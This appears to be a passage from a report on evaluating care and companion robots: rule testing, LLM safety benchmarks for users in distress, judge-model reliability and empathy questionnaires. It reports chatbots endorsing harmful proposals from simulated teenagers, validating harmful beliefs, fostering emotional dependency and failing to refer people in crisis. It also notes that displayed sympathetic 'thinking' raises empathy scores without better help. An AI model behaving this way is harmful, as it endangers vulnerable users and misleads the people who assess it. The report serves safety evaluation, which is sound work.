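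Under the meal rule, the patient's distress can affect which food the robot brings. When the patient is ready, the robot delivers the planned meal. If the patient wants something outside the diet, the robot explains why the diet matters and still delivers the planned meal. If the patient wants something else and is "particularly distressed" or has done well enough in training, the robot brings a different food that the diet allows.

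This exception is humane and does the patient no medical harm, but it treats distress only as a reason to change the menu. If a woman is crying because her daughter has not visited and she asks for other food, she gets a different dinner, but the rule does not require the robot to ask what is wrong or tell a nurse. If she does not ask for other food, she gets the planned meal and no other response.

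Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews. All worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods, and none took part as a patient, nurse or physiotherapist. One helped add a rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of being tired while exercising, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. A robot could follow this rule and still talk over every emotional cue the patient gives.

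### Results of the 750 tests

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcement software on 750 cases they generated, each with random values for the conditions and a list of the responses the rules required. The software returned the required responses in all 750. The robot received its instructions an average of 76 milliseconds after the simulated conditions changed, and the slowest case took 104 milliseconds.

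They also ran 5,500 tests on 110 artificial rule sets to see how the delay would grow. Evaluation time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Sets of about 300 clauses still took around 300 milliseconds or less, and the rehabilitation robot has only 23 clauses. Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, although the measurement stops when the robot receives the instruction. The robot must also reach a stable state before it can safely change tasks, which could take much longer if it is carrying a tray.

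No patient took part in these tests. A program set the conditions directly, switching "particularly distressed" on or off, and simulated the robot's movements. The researchers ran it on a small wheeled robot so that a real assistive robot's own perception would not influence the simulated conditions. They later tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked for the user's input as the rule requires. The ARI prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it omits the one-minute rest included in the rule model.

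### What 750 passes prove

A run of tests without a failure does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the software fails on a share *p* of inputs, it will pass *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 750 passes, the bound is 3 ÷ 750, or 0.4 per cent.

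The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases, and it is much weaker for rare combinations. Under the exercise rule, the robot alerts a nurse only if four conditions are all true: the patient has stopped, did too few repetitions, has already received encouragement and has a physical problem. If each condition were independently true in half of the tests, all four would be true in about 47 of the 750. The bound for that clause would then be about 6 per cent. Excluding cases outside training time would raise it further.

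Random testing is inefficient for checking such a rule. Four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations, so a tester could try them all. Before testing, someone who has not seen the software, preferably a physiotherapist, should write down the right response to each combination. De Sanctis and colleagues derived their expected responses from the same interpretation of "unless" that the software uses, so their tests could show that the software follows this interpretation but could not reveal that it sends encouragement to a man in pain.

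The robot also has to notice distress before it can respond to it:

*share of duties met = share of distress detected × share of detections that lead to the right response*

Even with perfect rule software, a robot that detects 85 per cent of distress can respond as required to at most 85 per cent of it. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this robot passed 750 tests out of 750, even if only about 80 per cent of distressed residents got the help the rule requires. That would be the result if the software failed at the 0.4 per cent bound and 95 per cent of messages reached a carer (0.85 × 0.996 × 0.95).

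### Robots that compose their own replies

The rehabilitation robot chooses from a fixed list of responses, but a companion robot that converses through a large language model composes each reply, so testers cannot list the correct outputs in advance. Instead, they specify what an acceptable reply must contain and avoid, then test the robot in many situations.

The simplest method is a scenario suite, a fixed set of situations with criteria for judging the replies. For *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues recruited clinicians and crisis counsellors to write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has about ten yes-or-no criteria, weighted by importance. A fixed script makes it easy to compare systems, but the scripted user carries on unchanged whatever the robot says, even if it is hurtful.

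A second language model can play a simulated user who reacts to the robot's replies. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) created 100 such users for *VERA-MH*, who differ in age, isolation, suicide risk and willingness to discuss that risk. They recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user, and applied the method to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) moves its simulated users through four stages, from casual talk to moderate distress with thoughts of harm. The early stages would matter most for a care robot, because residents are more often frustrated or lonely than in crisis.

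Simulated users are not yet good substitutes for people who hint at their feelings. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked clinicians to rate conversations with an earlier set of ten simulated users. The clinicians found the users mostly realistic as people with mental health concerns but only somewhat realistic in how they communicated. Their ratings of how openly a user disclosed distress matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5 per cent of the time. A simulated user labelled "reticent" may therefore say plainly what is wrong, which makes the robot's task easier.

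*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with human actors playing patients with breathing problems. The actors used about 13 words and more than one interjection per turn, counting fillers and hesitations as interjections. Every model used fewer interjections and kept closer to the clinician's last question than the actors did. People can reveal unease by hesitating or changing the subject, so a robot tested only on simulated users gets little exposure to these signs.

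There is less evidence on dementia. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), 14 people with experience of dementia care rated 112 turns by a simulated person with Alzheimer's disease and found them moderately to highly plausible overall. This is encouraging for early testing, but a web-based simulation cannot reproduce physical reactions, such as pulling away from a robot's arm.

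Human actors can test whether a robot notices signs of distress. Medical schools train actors as standardised patients, who present the same case in the same way to every student. In a robot test, an actor can sigh before saying "yes", turn away or guard a sore arm, and the robot has to detect the cue with its own cameras and microphones. Actors cost much more than simulations, and software may recognise their posed distress more easily than real distress. A sensible plan would use simulated users to search widely for bad replies and actors to test the physical robot on a smaller set of cases.

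Testers also need to repeat each case, because a language model may answer the same remark differently each time. If a robot gives a harmful reply to a particular remark one time in ten, three runs will miss the problem 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), and ten runs will miss it 35 per cent of the time. About 30 runs are needed to bring that below 5 per cent. Rein and colleagues ran each model three times on every conversation, which is enough for a stable average over 718 conversations but too few to judge how a model handles any single conversation.

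### Language models as judges

Researchers often use another language model to judge the replies. Bentley and colleagues tested this on 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation for safety, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. Agreement between GPT-4o, acting as judge, and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, but this comparison favours the judge because a consensus is more consistent than any one clinician's ratings. With GPT-4o counted as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so it agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

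A model used as a judge can agree with clinicians overall and still miss serious failures. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges identified only 77 to 85 per cent of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at high potential for harm. A safety report based on such a judge would miss roughly one serious failure in five. When the same judge rated the conversations five times, its ratings agreed with each other at 0.92 to 0.98, so repeating the judgement would correct few of these errors. People need to read a sample of the replies that the judge passed as well as those it failed.

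The clinicians are an imperfect standard too. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. Rein and colleagues found that clinicians agreed reasonably well on whether a final reply met specific criteria, with a kappa of 0.64. When the clinicians labelled conversations turn by turn, agreement fell to about 0.03, and the researchers withdrew that part of the analysis. An assessor should therefore distrust any claim to identify the exact turn at which a robot's behaviour became unsafe.

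Judge models can also favour models from their own family. *CompanionBench* (2026) warns that this preference distorts rankings when there is only one judge, and Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several. Rein and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, and a second panel with no members in common produced almost the same ranking.

### What recent evaluations found

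Most of the evidence comes from chat applications, often with simulated teenagers as users. It is still relevant to talking robots, which may use the same models.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (August 2025) describes tests in which Clark posed as three troubled teenagers to ten chatbots. Each teenager asked each chatbot to support two harmful proposals, such as avoiding all human contact for a month. Clark counted 19 endorsements of the 60 proposals, although his tables add up to 20. Nomi, a companion chatbot, endorsed five of its six proposals, Replika endorsed three, and ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each.

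Two months later, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar gap across 25 chatbots. Paediatricians who did not know which chatbot they were rating judged that general assistants recognised the need for further care in 90 per cent of conversations and companions in 40 per cent. Companions referred the user to a specific service in only 11 per cent of conversations.

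*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of companion products. It collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each between publicly available products and simulated people in suicidal crisis. The table gives the share of conversations in which the judge found at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

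| Product, as tested by July 2026 | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85 to 92.5 per cent |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5 per cent |
| Replika | 76.7 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 per cent |

Grok 4.3 fully recognised the crisis in 85 per cent of conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. The companions often listened without judgement but rarely referred anyone to a crisis service. A test that scored only recognition and warmth would have missed much of the danger. A Character.AI "bully" character talking to an elderly widow had the highest count of harmful behaviour of any combination.

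Liao and colleagues used one judge, GPT-5.4, from the same family as one of the products. Their six experts reviewed the scoring guide's definitions but not the judge's verdicts. The small difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is therefore uncertain, but the judge's bias towards its own family is unlikely to explain the gap between 10 and 90 per cent.

Rein and colleagues found a milder version of the same weakness in 25 models. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action that clinicians had specified for getting help, though most of these replies still offered some route to a human. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 per cent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 per cent.

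Muse Spark 1.2 also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words. A robot speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would take about five minutes to say a reply of that length to someone in distress. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the model fell from first place to seventh. A care home should therefore choose a model for a talking robot by its performance on short spoken replies.

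Tests designed for older people can create a different problem by rewarding replies that draw attention to age. *GrandGuard* (2026) contains 10,404 prompts and replies about risks to older users. It counts a reply as safe only if it avoids harm and explicitly acknowledges an age-related vulnerability. That requirement makes sense when a user asks about climbing a ladder after a hip operation. But a robot trained to pass the test could end up reminding an 85-year-old of her frailty several times a day, which would be hard to reconcile with treating her with dignity.

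Dependence is harder to test because it develops over weeks, and most testers, including Belli and colleagues, judge each conversation separately. *INTIMA* (2025) draws on theories of attachment to test whether a model encourages companionship. Rein and colleagues include 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to draw Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into bad behaviour. They recorded emotional dependency in ten. These were deliberate attacks on one model, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it suggests that short tests miss something. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards need strengthening.

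Software that looks for signs of dependence in transcripts misses many of them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), detectors based on three language models found 33 to 78 per cent of the cases of emotional distress after a conflict, depending on the model and the instructions. The scores are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests the test contained only nine such cases.

### What only deployment can show

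A care home must keep records once the robot is in use to learn how often its residents become distressed near it, or what happens when the night carer's phone is switched off, because a scenario suite cannot measure either.

The first record is an incident log. For each trigger, it should give the time, the conditions the robot detected, the clause it selected, what it did and whether help arrived. Clark argues that companies should preserve chatbot conversations for review, and the case for keeping records is at least as strong for a machine that can also touch people. However, the log will omit any trigger the robot fails to notice, such as a resident crying.

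Auditors therefore have to sample the quiet periods as well. They could compare the log with carers' notes at random times, which is less intrusive than listening to bedroom recordings. If they find no missed episodes in 60 quiet periods, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent for the miss rate. At that rate, a robot that checks a resident 144 times a day could still make about seven misses a day, so the audit has to continue.

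Complaints can reveal problems that no tester anticipated, such as a voice that sounds like a resident's late husband. But many people with dementia will not make a formal complaint, so staff should also record behaviour that amounts to one, such as regularly turning the robot to face the wall.

Updating a robot's language model can make all earlier test evidence obsolete. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of the model on deliberately difficult cases. The score for avoiding emotional reliance improved from 0.507 to 0.976 and the score for mental health from 0.273 to 0.926, while the score for extremism fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925. A robot connected to the model would have changed its behaviour towards lonely users within seven weeks, even though its body and name stayed the same.

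Liao and colleagues note that companies update companion applications without publishing version numbers. A care home may therefore not know that its robot has changed. The care home's contract should require the supplier to announce every change to the language model, its instructions, the rules, the sensors or the alarm thresholds, and to repeat the affected tests before the change reaches residents.

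### A minimum test record

The table sets out what an assessor could reasonably ask to see for one obligation, the requirement that a robot leading exercises must promptly pause and acknowledge an emotional cue. The numbers of trials are suggestions.

| Part of the record | What it should contain for the exercise rule |
|---|---|
| Obligation and version | The exact rule, the versions of all software and models, the alarm thresholds and the test date |
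| Rule software | Every combination of conditions, with the right response written by someone who had not seen the code |
| Detection | Cues caught, cues missed and false alarms, among people similar in age and health to the users, and how the testers knew what those people felt |
| Physical robot | 60 trials with at least 12 actors, including spoken cues, sighs and silent withdrawal, with measured times |
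| Wording | At least 30 replies to each of a varied set of remarks, the judge's agreement with clinicians, and a human reading of all failures and a sample of passes |
| Help | Whether messages reached a carer and how long the carer took to come |
| Use | Incidents, complaints, results of sampled audits, and the changes that require a new test |

The record should report the number of failures in the physical trials, because demanding a perfect run would encourage testers to choose easy cases. A robot that catches 85 per cent of cues would succeed, on average, in at most about 51 of the 60 trials. With 51 successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 74 to 92 per cent, and it would be wider if trials with the same actor tended to have similar results. The home would then know that carers still have to watch for the cues the robot misses.

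## How people respond to empathic robots, and how this is measured

Perceived empathy is how empathic a robot seems to the person interacting with it. A robot can pause an exercise, acknowledge a resident's cue and fetch a carer on time, and the resident may still find it cold. Researchers usually measure perceived empathy with a questionnaire. A high score shows that people responded well to something in the robot's manner, but other evidence is needed to show that the robot understood or helped them.

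### What the questionnaires ask

The best-known questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, comes from medicine. Patients answer ten questions about a clinician on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total between 10 and 50. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* lists the questions, which include how good the doctor was at really listening, fully understanding the patient's concerns, showing care and compassion, and making a plan of action with the patient.

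According to *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, CARE is based on a definition of relational empathy in which the clinician understands the patient's situation and feelings, communicates that understanding and checks that it is accurate, then acts on it in a helpful way. CARE's developers interviewed patients and used their comments on each question, so that the measure would make sense to people from any social background.

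*Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* reports that CARE was validated in 2004 with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. Alpha indicates how closely people's answers to the different questions are related. A high value does not prove that the questions measure empathy, because it can also occur when patients form one overall impression and give it in all ten answers. *Perceived Relational Empathy and Resilience in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports a result consistent with this explanation for the Italian version, in which a single factor accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in answers.

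Researchers have adapted CARE for robots, but the evidence from doctors' patients does not automatically apply to this use. Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, combined some CARE questions with items from a friendship questionnaire. They dropped the statement "I think Nao had fun during this interaction" because the other answers were more consistent with each other without it. Some of the original CARE questions also suit robots badly, since a companion robot has no treatment plan to make.

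The Robot's Perceived Empathy (RoPE) scale, published in 2019, is specific to robots. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)* (2024) lists 16 statements, half about understanding ("the robot knows me and my needs") and half about response ("the robot comforts me when I am upset"). The scale met 5 of the database's 13 quality criteria, and its developers reported no test of reliability or validity. The statement "no matter what I tell about myself, the robot acts just the same" is ambiguous, since a user who agrees with it could be praising the robot for never judging her or complaining that it never listens.

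Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, did much more testing. With the help of 30 experts, they produced 100 candidate statements. They cut these down using answers from 324 people and checked the result on another 396. Users respond to each of the ten remaining statements with a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Six statements measure emotional responsiveness, such as "The system considered my mental state". Four measure understanding and trust, such as "The system understood my needs". The total is

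*PETS = 0.6 × emotional responsiveness + 0.4 × understanding and trust,*

which is simply the average of the ten sliders.

This total can hide a difference that matters in care. A robot that scores 80 for responsiveness and 30 for understanding gets 60 overall, and so does one that scores 40 and 90. The first is charming but doesn't recognize what the user needs, while the second is less warm but does. A care home should ask for both scores.

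Some of the statements are also doubtful measures of good treatment. "The system expressed emotions" gives a robot a higher score for displaying feelings it does not have. "I trusted the system" counts trust as part of empathy, although people also trust machines that have no empathy, such as lifts. Every statement is positively worded, so people who tend to agree with statements will give higher scores, as Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge.

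| | CARE | RoPE | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for | Clinicians | Robots | Any interactive technology |
| Items and score | 10 questions, total 10 to 50 | 16 statements in the database's list (the PETS paper counts 18) | 10 statements, average 0 to 100 |
| Covers helpful action | Yes, including a plan of action | Yes, "helps me when I need it" | Only support in coping with an emotional situation |
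| Tested on | Patients, in several languages | No reliability or validity test reported | 720 online participants who imagined using a system |

None of the 720 people in the PETS studies used the systems they rated. They listened to or watched invented scenes, two of which featured a care robot, and imagined themselves as the user. The average age in each sample was between 32 and 36.

Other questionnaires have similar gaps. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 instruments for studying how people regard social and domestic robots. Developers had checked 26 of them for internal consistency, but none for measurement error (how much a score varies by chance) or responsiveness (whether the score changes when the thing it measures changes). One questionnaire for older adults had 41 items and a validation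 sample of 21 people. Another, about feeling safe with robots in elder care, was tested on 100 people with an average age of 35.

### The same score in two languages

The Chinese version of PETS shows why it would be a mistake for a manufacturer to use one pass mark in every country where it sells a robot. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 people in mainland China with 200 people, most of them living in Europe, who had used the English version. In each group, 50 people watched each of four videos, two of an empathic companion and two of an ordinary app for the same task.

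| System in the video | Median score, English version | Median score, Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic robot for a board game | 80.6 | 74.4 |
| Ordinary game app | 34.5 | 60.0 |
| Empathic voice assistant for office work | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Ordinary office app | 14.1 | 58.3 |

The two groups gave the empathic systems similar scores, but the Chinese participants rated the ordinary apps far higher. If the pass mark were 55, an office program that does little more than show notifications would pass with its typical Chinese score but fail by 41 points with its typical score on the English version.

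The translation performed well. The same two factors appeared in both languages, each statement was tied to its factor about equally strongly, and people with the same underlying view gave roughly the same answers to each statement. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and usually consider it enough to justify comparing averages. However, the tests cannot detect a habit that affects all ten answers equally. If people in one group avoid the bottom of every slider, the shift looks like a real difference in perceived empathy.

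Schmidmaier and colleagues consider that explanation plausible, because earlier research found that Chinese respondents gave fewer extreme rejections than British ones. They also note that they recruited the two groups through different companies, and that people in different cultures may interpret a lack of empathy differently. Their data cannot separate these possibilities.

Comparing each robot with an ordinary machine tested in the same country would help, but scores from different countries still would not be interchangeable. The empathic systems outscored the ordinary ones by 46 and 56 points in the English-language group, but by only 14 and 17 in the Chinese group.

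### Experiments with robots

Johanson and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the University of Auckland in which 181 people, most of them students, pretended to visit their doctor. The receptionist was Nao, a small humanoid robot. In one group it leaned forward while the person spoke. In another it varied the pitch of its voice, and in a third it disclosed supposed weaknesses, such as being nervous or sometimes forgetting things. A fourth group met a neutral robot. Each visit lasted about three minutes.

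| Robot's behaviour | Mean empathy score | Time spent looking at the robot | People who leaned towards it | People who laughed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0 | 69 per cent | 8 of 43 | 8 of 43 |
| Changed its pitch | 41.3 | 73 per cent | 17 of 43 | 9 of 43 |
| Disclosed weaknesses | 43.8 | 76 per cent | 20 of 42 | 20 of 42 |
| Leaned forward | 44.2 | 79 per cent | 31 of 46 | 10 of 46 |

The robot's behaviour clearly changed what people did, but the differences in empathy scores could easily have arisen by chance (*P* = 0.13). Which robot people met accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in how long they looked at it. The published statistics imply that it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in empathy scores. The researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of about 9 per cent, so the trial was too small to determine whether leaning forward makes a robot seem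 slightly more empathic.

Novelty may also have made differences between the robots harder to detect in the ratings. Of the 181 participants, 148 had never interacted with a robot before, and many were excited to meet one. They had nothing to compare it with, so even the neutral robot may have seemed very attentive. Johanson and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour is more sensitive than asking people afterwards. But looking and laughing are signs of interest, which people can also show for reasons unrelated to a robot's empathy.

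In a later study, the same research group first showed 100 people a video of a nurse robot and collected ratings, to give them a basis for comparison. The group then randomly assigned them to a second video to test the effect of empathy statements and nodding. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite the study among those in which empathic behaviour increased trust. However, the participants watched the robot respond to someone else and did not interact with it themselves.

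The largest recent experiment with older people also used video. Besser, Zeigler-Hill and Mazuz (2026), in *Reflecting the Self*, randomly assigned 527 older adults (average age 73) to watch a robot behave either empathically or coldly. Those who saw the empathic robot found it more likeable and humanlike. They also reported more "perceived recognition", the feeling of being seen, acknowledged and valued. They did not consider it safer or more intelligent, and they were no keener to use it.

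The result for recognition is odd because the robot in the video had not seen or acknowledged any of the respondents. They may have imagined themselves in the scene or been describing a general impression of warmth.

Besser and colleagues also found that participants who scored high on "narcissistic rivalry", a tendency to be defensive and sensitive to threats, felt less recognised by the empathic robot and rated it less favourably. This pattern reversed with the cold robot. After the researchers adjusted for personality and perceived recognition, the cold robot was rated more intelligent, safer and more desirable to use than the empathic one.

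That last finding is weaker than the simple comparison between the two groups because it adjusts for perceived recognition, which depends partly on which video people saw. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can distort the treatment's apparent effect. The personality finding is still a reason to let users choose how a robot behaves, since a man who hates being fussed over may prefer one that brings his tablets and says little.

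Studies in which older people meet a robot in person are usually much smaller. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people aged 70 or over to talk with both a human and Navel, a 72-centimetre humanoid robot. About half met the robot first. Stress did not differ significantly between the two conversations, and participants' heart rates were slightly lower with the robot.

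Researchers who studied 35 people concluded that robots can engage older adults without causing strain. The result is encouraging, but a study of this size would often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. A lower heart rate could mean that people were relaxed, or that the robot interested them less. The researchers also relied partly on software that reads facial expressions, which tends to be less accurate on older faces. Participants rated how friendly and calming the robot was but did not rate the human, so those ratings have no comparison.

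A hidden experimenter chose Navel's replies from a script, whereas an autonomous robot might have replied at the wrong moment or misunderstood what participants said. Yamamoto and colleagues excluded anyone with diagnosed dementia.

### Warmth that passes for understanding

A robot can seem empathic while being wrong about how someone feels. *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*, a 2010 experiment with 133 people, tested this. Participants saw videos of a robot responding to someone in a good or bad situation. The robot's response matched the person's feelings, was neutral, or did not match them.

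People trusted the robot less when its response did not match the situation. Yet when the situation was bad, they rated its empathic abilities more highly if it responded as though things were going well, perhaps because they took cheerfulness for kindness. The empathy rating rose even though the robot had misread the person, so a high rating cannot replace a test of accuracy.

More recent studies of voice assistants and chatbots also suggest that manner strongly influences how people respond. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults storyboards in which an assistant called Robin gives a man reminders or emergency alerts and explains why. Participants preferred an agreeable Robin whether its explanation drew on past conversations or on current readings from sensors in the home. Content also mattered, as participants responded especially well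 to explanations based on current readings when the storyboard showed an emergency.

In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot displayed emotionally supportive "thinking" to some users and no thinking to others. The average PETS score was 55.6 with the supportive display and 45.8 without it. (The paper's *P* value of 0.0033 for the overall test appears to be a slip, since the test statistic corresponds to about 0.03.) A company could therefore raise its score by about ten points by showing users a few sympathetic thoughts, without making the system any better at identifying what they need.

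Politeness can raise scores too. Besser and colleagues note that early research found people are polite to machines. A resident may be reluctant to criticise a robot while it is facing her, or to disappoint the student who brought it. Someone independent should collect the ratings after the robot has left the room.

### Chatbots compared with clinicians

The evidence people most often cite for artificial empathy comes from text. The review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the two. In 13 of them, raters judged at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the professionals. The two exceptions were in dermatology.

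The reviewers could pool results from 13 studies, all using versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The standardised mean difference was 0.87 in the chatbot's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This measure expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot reply scores higher than a randomly chosen professional's is

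*Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.73,*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chatbot would therefore win about 73 per cent of such comparisons.

The results behind the average varied widely. Individual estimates ranged from 2.08 in the chatbot's favour, for replies to patients' complaints, to 0.99 in favour of dermatologists. The pooled difference for the nine GPT-4 studies was 1.03, but those studies varied so much that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from no difference to one of about 2.1.

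The measurements were also crude. In 14 of the 15 studies, researchers used unvalidated or custom tools, most often a single question with answers from 1 to 5. The other study used the validated CARE scale, which runs from 10 to 50, to compare ChatGPT with neurologists, and ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher. That is a standardised difference of 0.15, the smallest of the pooled results that favoured a chatbot. This is a reason for caution, although one study cannot prove that better questionnaires shrink the effect, especially one that used just four patient emails.

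Some of the raters were doctors or medical students, and others stood in for patients. None was a patient waiting for an answer to their own question. The reviewers point out that patients and professionals can rate the same care differently.

Length may explain part of the advantage. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of the surgical staff, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from theirs. A care robot's spoken replies have to be brief. Nearly all the studies also hid which replies came from a machine, but a robot's users can see that it is a machine, and in many places its provider must tell them so. The review cites research in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once readers learned where they came from.

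The review supports the limited claim that a language model can give a talking robot words that observers often rate as more empathic than a professional's written reply. This was true of models from 2023, and current ones may do better. The result does not extend to the robot's voice, timing or touch, or to whether it detects distress. Written replies are also the wrong comparison for a care home, where the alternative to the robot is usually a carer in the room or nobody.

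### Agitation, mood and loneliness

A robot can make people feel better without seeming to understand them. Yamamoto and colleagues cite studies in which PARO, a robotic seal, improved mood and engagement in people with dementia. PARO moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it, but it cannot follow what they say, so it would probably score low on the questionnaire item "The system understood my goals".

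The most informative trial, led by the nursing researcher Wendy Moyle and published in 2017, compared PARO with the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and with usual care. The researchers randomly assigned 28 care homes in Queensland, with 415 residents who had dementia, to one of these three arms. Residents in the two seal arms had the seal for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the trial.

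On video, residents with PARO showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups given PARO, a switched-off seal or usual care. PARO outperformed the switched-off seal only in engagement, with residents looking at it and talking to it more. Much of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold. Care homes could try an ordinary toy first to calm residents, but they have a better reason to buy the robot if they want residents to talk more.

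There is also some evidence that PARO reduces loneliness. In a trial published in 2013, researchers in Auckland randomly assigned 40 care-home residents to sessions with PARO or to ordinary activities. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell in the PARO group compared with the other group. The sample was small, and people with severe dementia cannot report loneliness on a questionnaire.

Studies in private homes are harder to interpret. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging, which supplies ElliQ to older residents, announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among users. The programme had no comparison group, and the agency was evaluating a product it had bought. Most studies of Hyodol, a talking doll that South Korean local authorities give to older people who live alone, have also compared the same users before and after they received it.

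Before-and-after comparisons tend to overstate the robot's benefit. Agencies usually offer robots to people who are particularly lonely at the time, and some of them would have felt better anyway. Suppose applicants score 10 points above average on a loneliness scale with a reliability of 0.8. If nothing in their lives changes, they will score about 8 points above average the next time (10 × 0.8), because their first scores partly reflected temporary factors such as a bad day. The robot would appear to have reduced their loneliness by 2 points even though it had no effect. Users may also get extra visits and phone calls from programme staff, which could help more than the robot.

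A single session is even weaker evidence. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice companion that talks with older people about their memories. After one session, 20 participants reported better mood and more social connection than before it. An hour of reminiscing with a friendly volunteer might have had the same effect, and nobody yet knows how people would feel after twenty sessions. To learn whether a robot reduces loneliness, researchers need to assign some people to a waiting list, give both groups the same human contact, and continue for months.

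### People who cannot complete a scale

CARE, RoPE and PETS all require someone to remember an interaction, understand abstract statements and choose a point on a scale. Many people with dementia cannot do this. If a manufacturer reports an average score from a care home, that score may describe only the residents who were well enough to answer.

Relatives or carers could fill in the questionnaire for the user, but they would report their own view of the robot. For example, a daughter may find the robot's voice soothing while her father is afraid of it. Schmidmaier and colleagues designed PETS for users and doubt that an outside observer can adequately capture what a user perceives.

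For these residents, recording behaviour makes more sense than estimating a perceived-empathy score. Observers can note whether a resident turns towards the robot or pushes it away, becomes more or less agitated, and accepts the robot the next time. A carer who knows her should help interpret the results, because a quiet resident may be calm or may have given up. Observers who can see the robot may expect it to help. Researchers could reduce this bias by filming residents with the robot out of the frame and mixing those clips with clips from ordinary care.

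### Why a pass mark is fragile

Suppose a care home decides to accept a robot only if users give it at least 60 on PETS. One person's score varies by chance, and the standard error of measurement estimates by how much:

*standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).*

In the original PETS study, the standard deviation for each system was between 16 and 23. Fifty-one people repeated the ratings 12 weeks later, and their first and second scores correlated at 0.89. With a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20 × √(1 − 0.89), or about 6.6 points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 13 points either way. A resident who gives the robot 60 might have a true score from 47 to 73.

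The true margin is probably wider, because widely separated scores raise a correlation, and the people who repeated the ratings had judged four systems with average scores from 16.3 to 75.5. The standard deviation across all four systems was about 30. If the scores of the people who took part twice had the same spread, the margin would be 1.96 × 30 × √0.11, or between 19 and 20 points.

Even with the narrower margin, a resident whose true score is 65 has a 23 per cent chance of giving a score below the pass mark of 60 on any one day. If the home surveys her again after a software update, her two scores must differ by more than about 18 points (1.96 × √2 × 6.6) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

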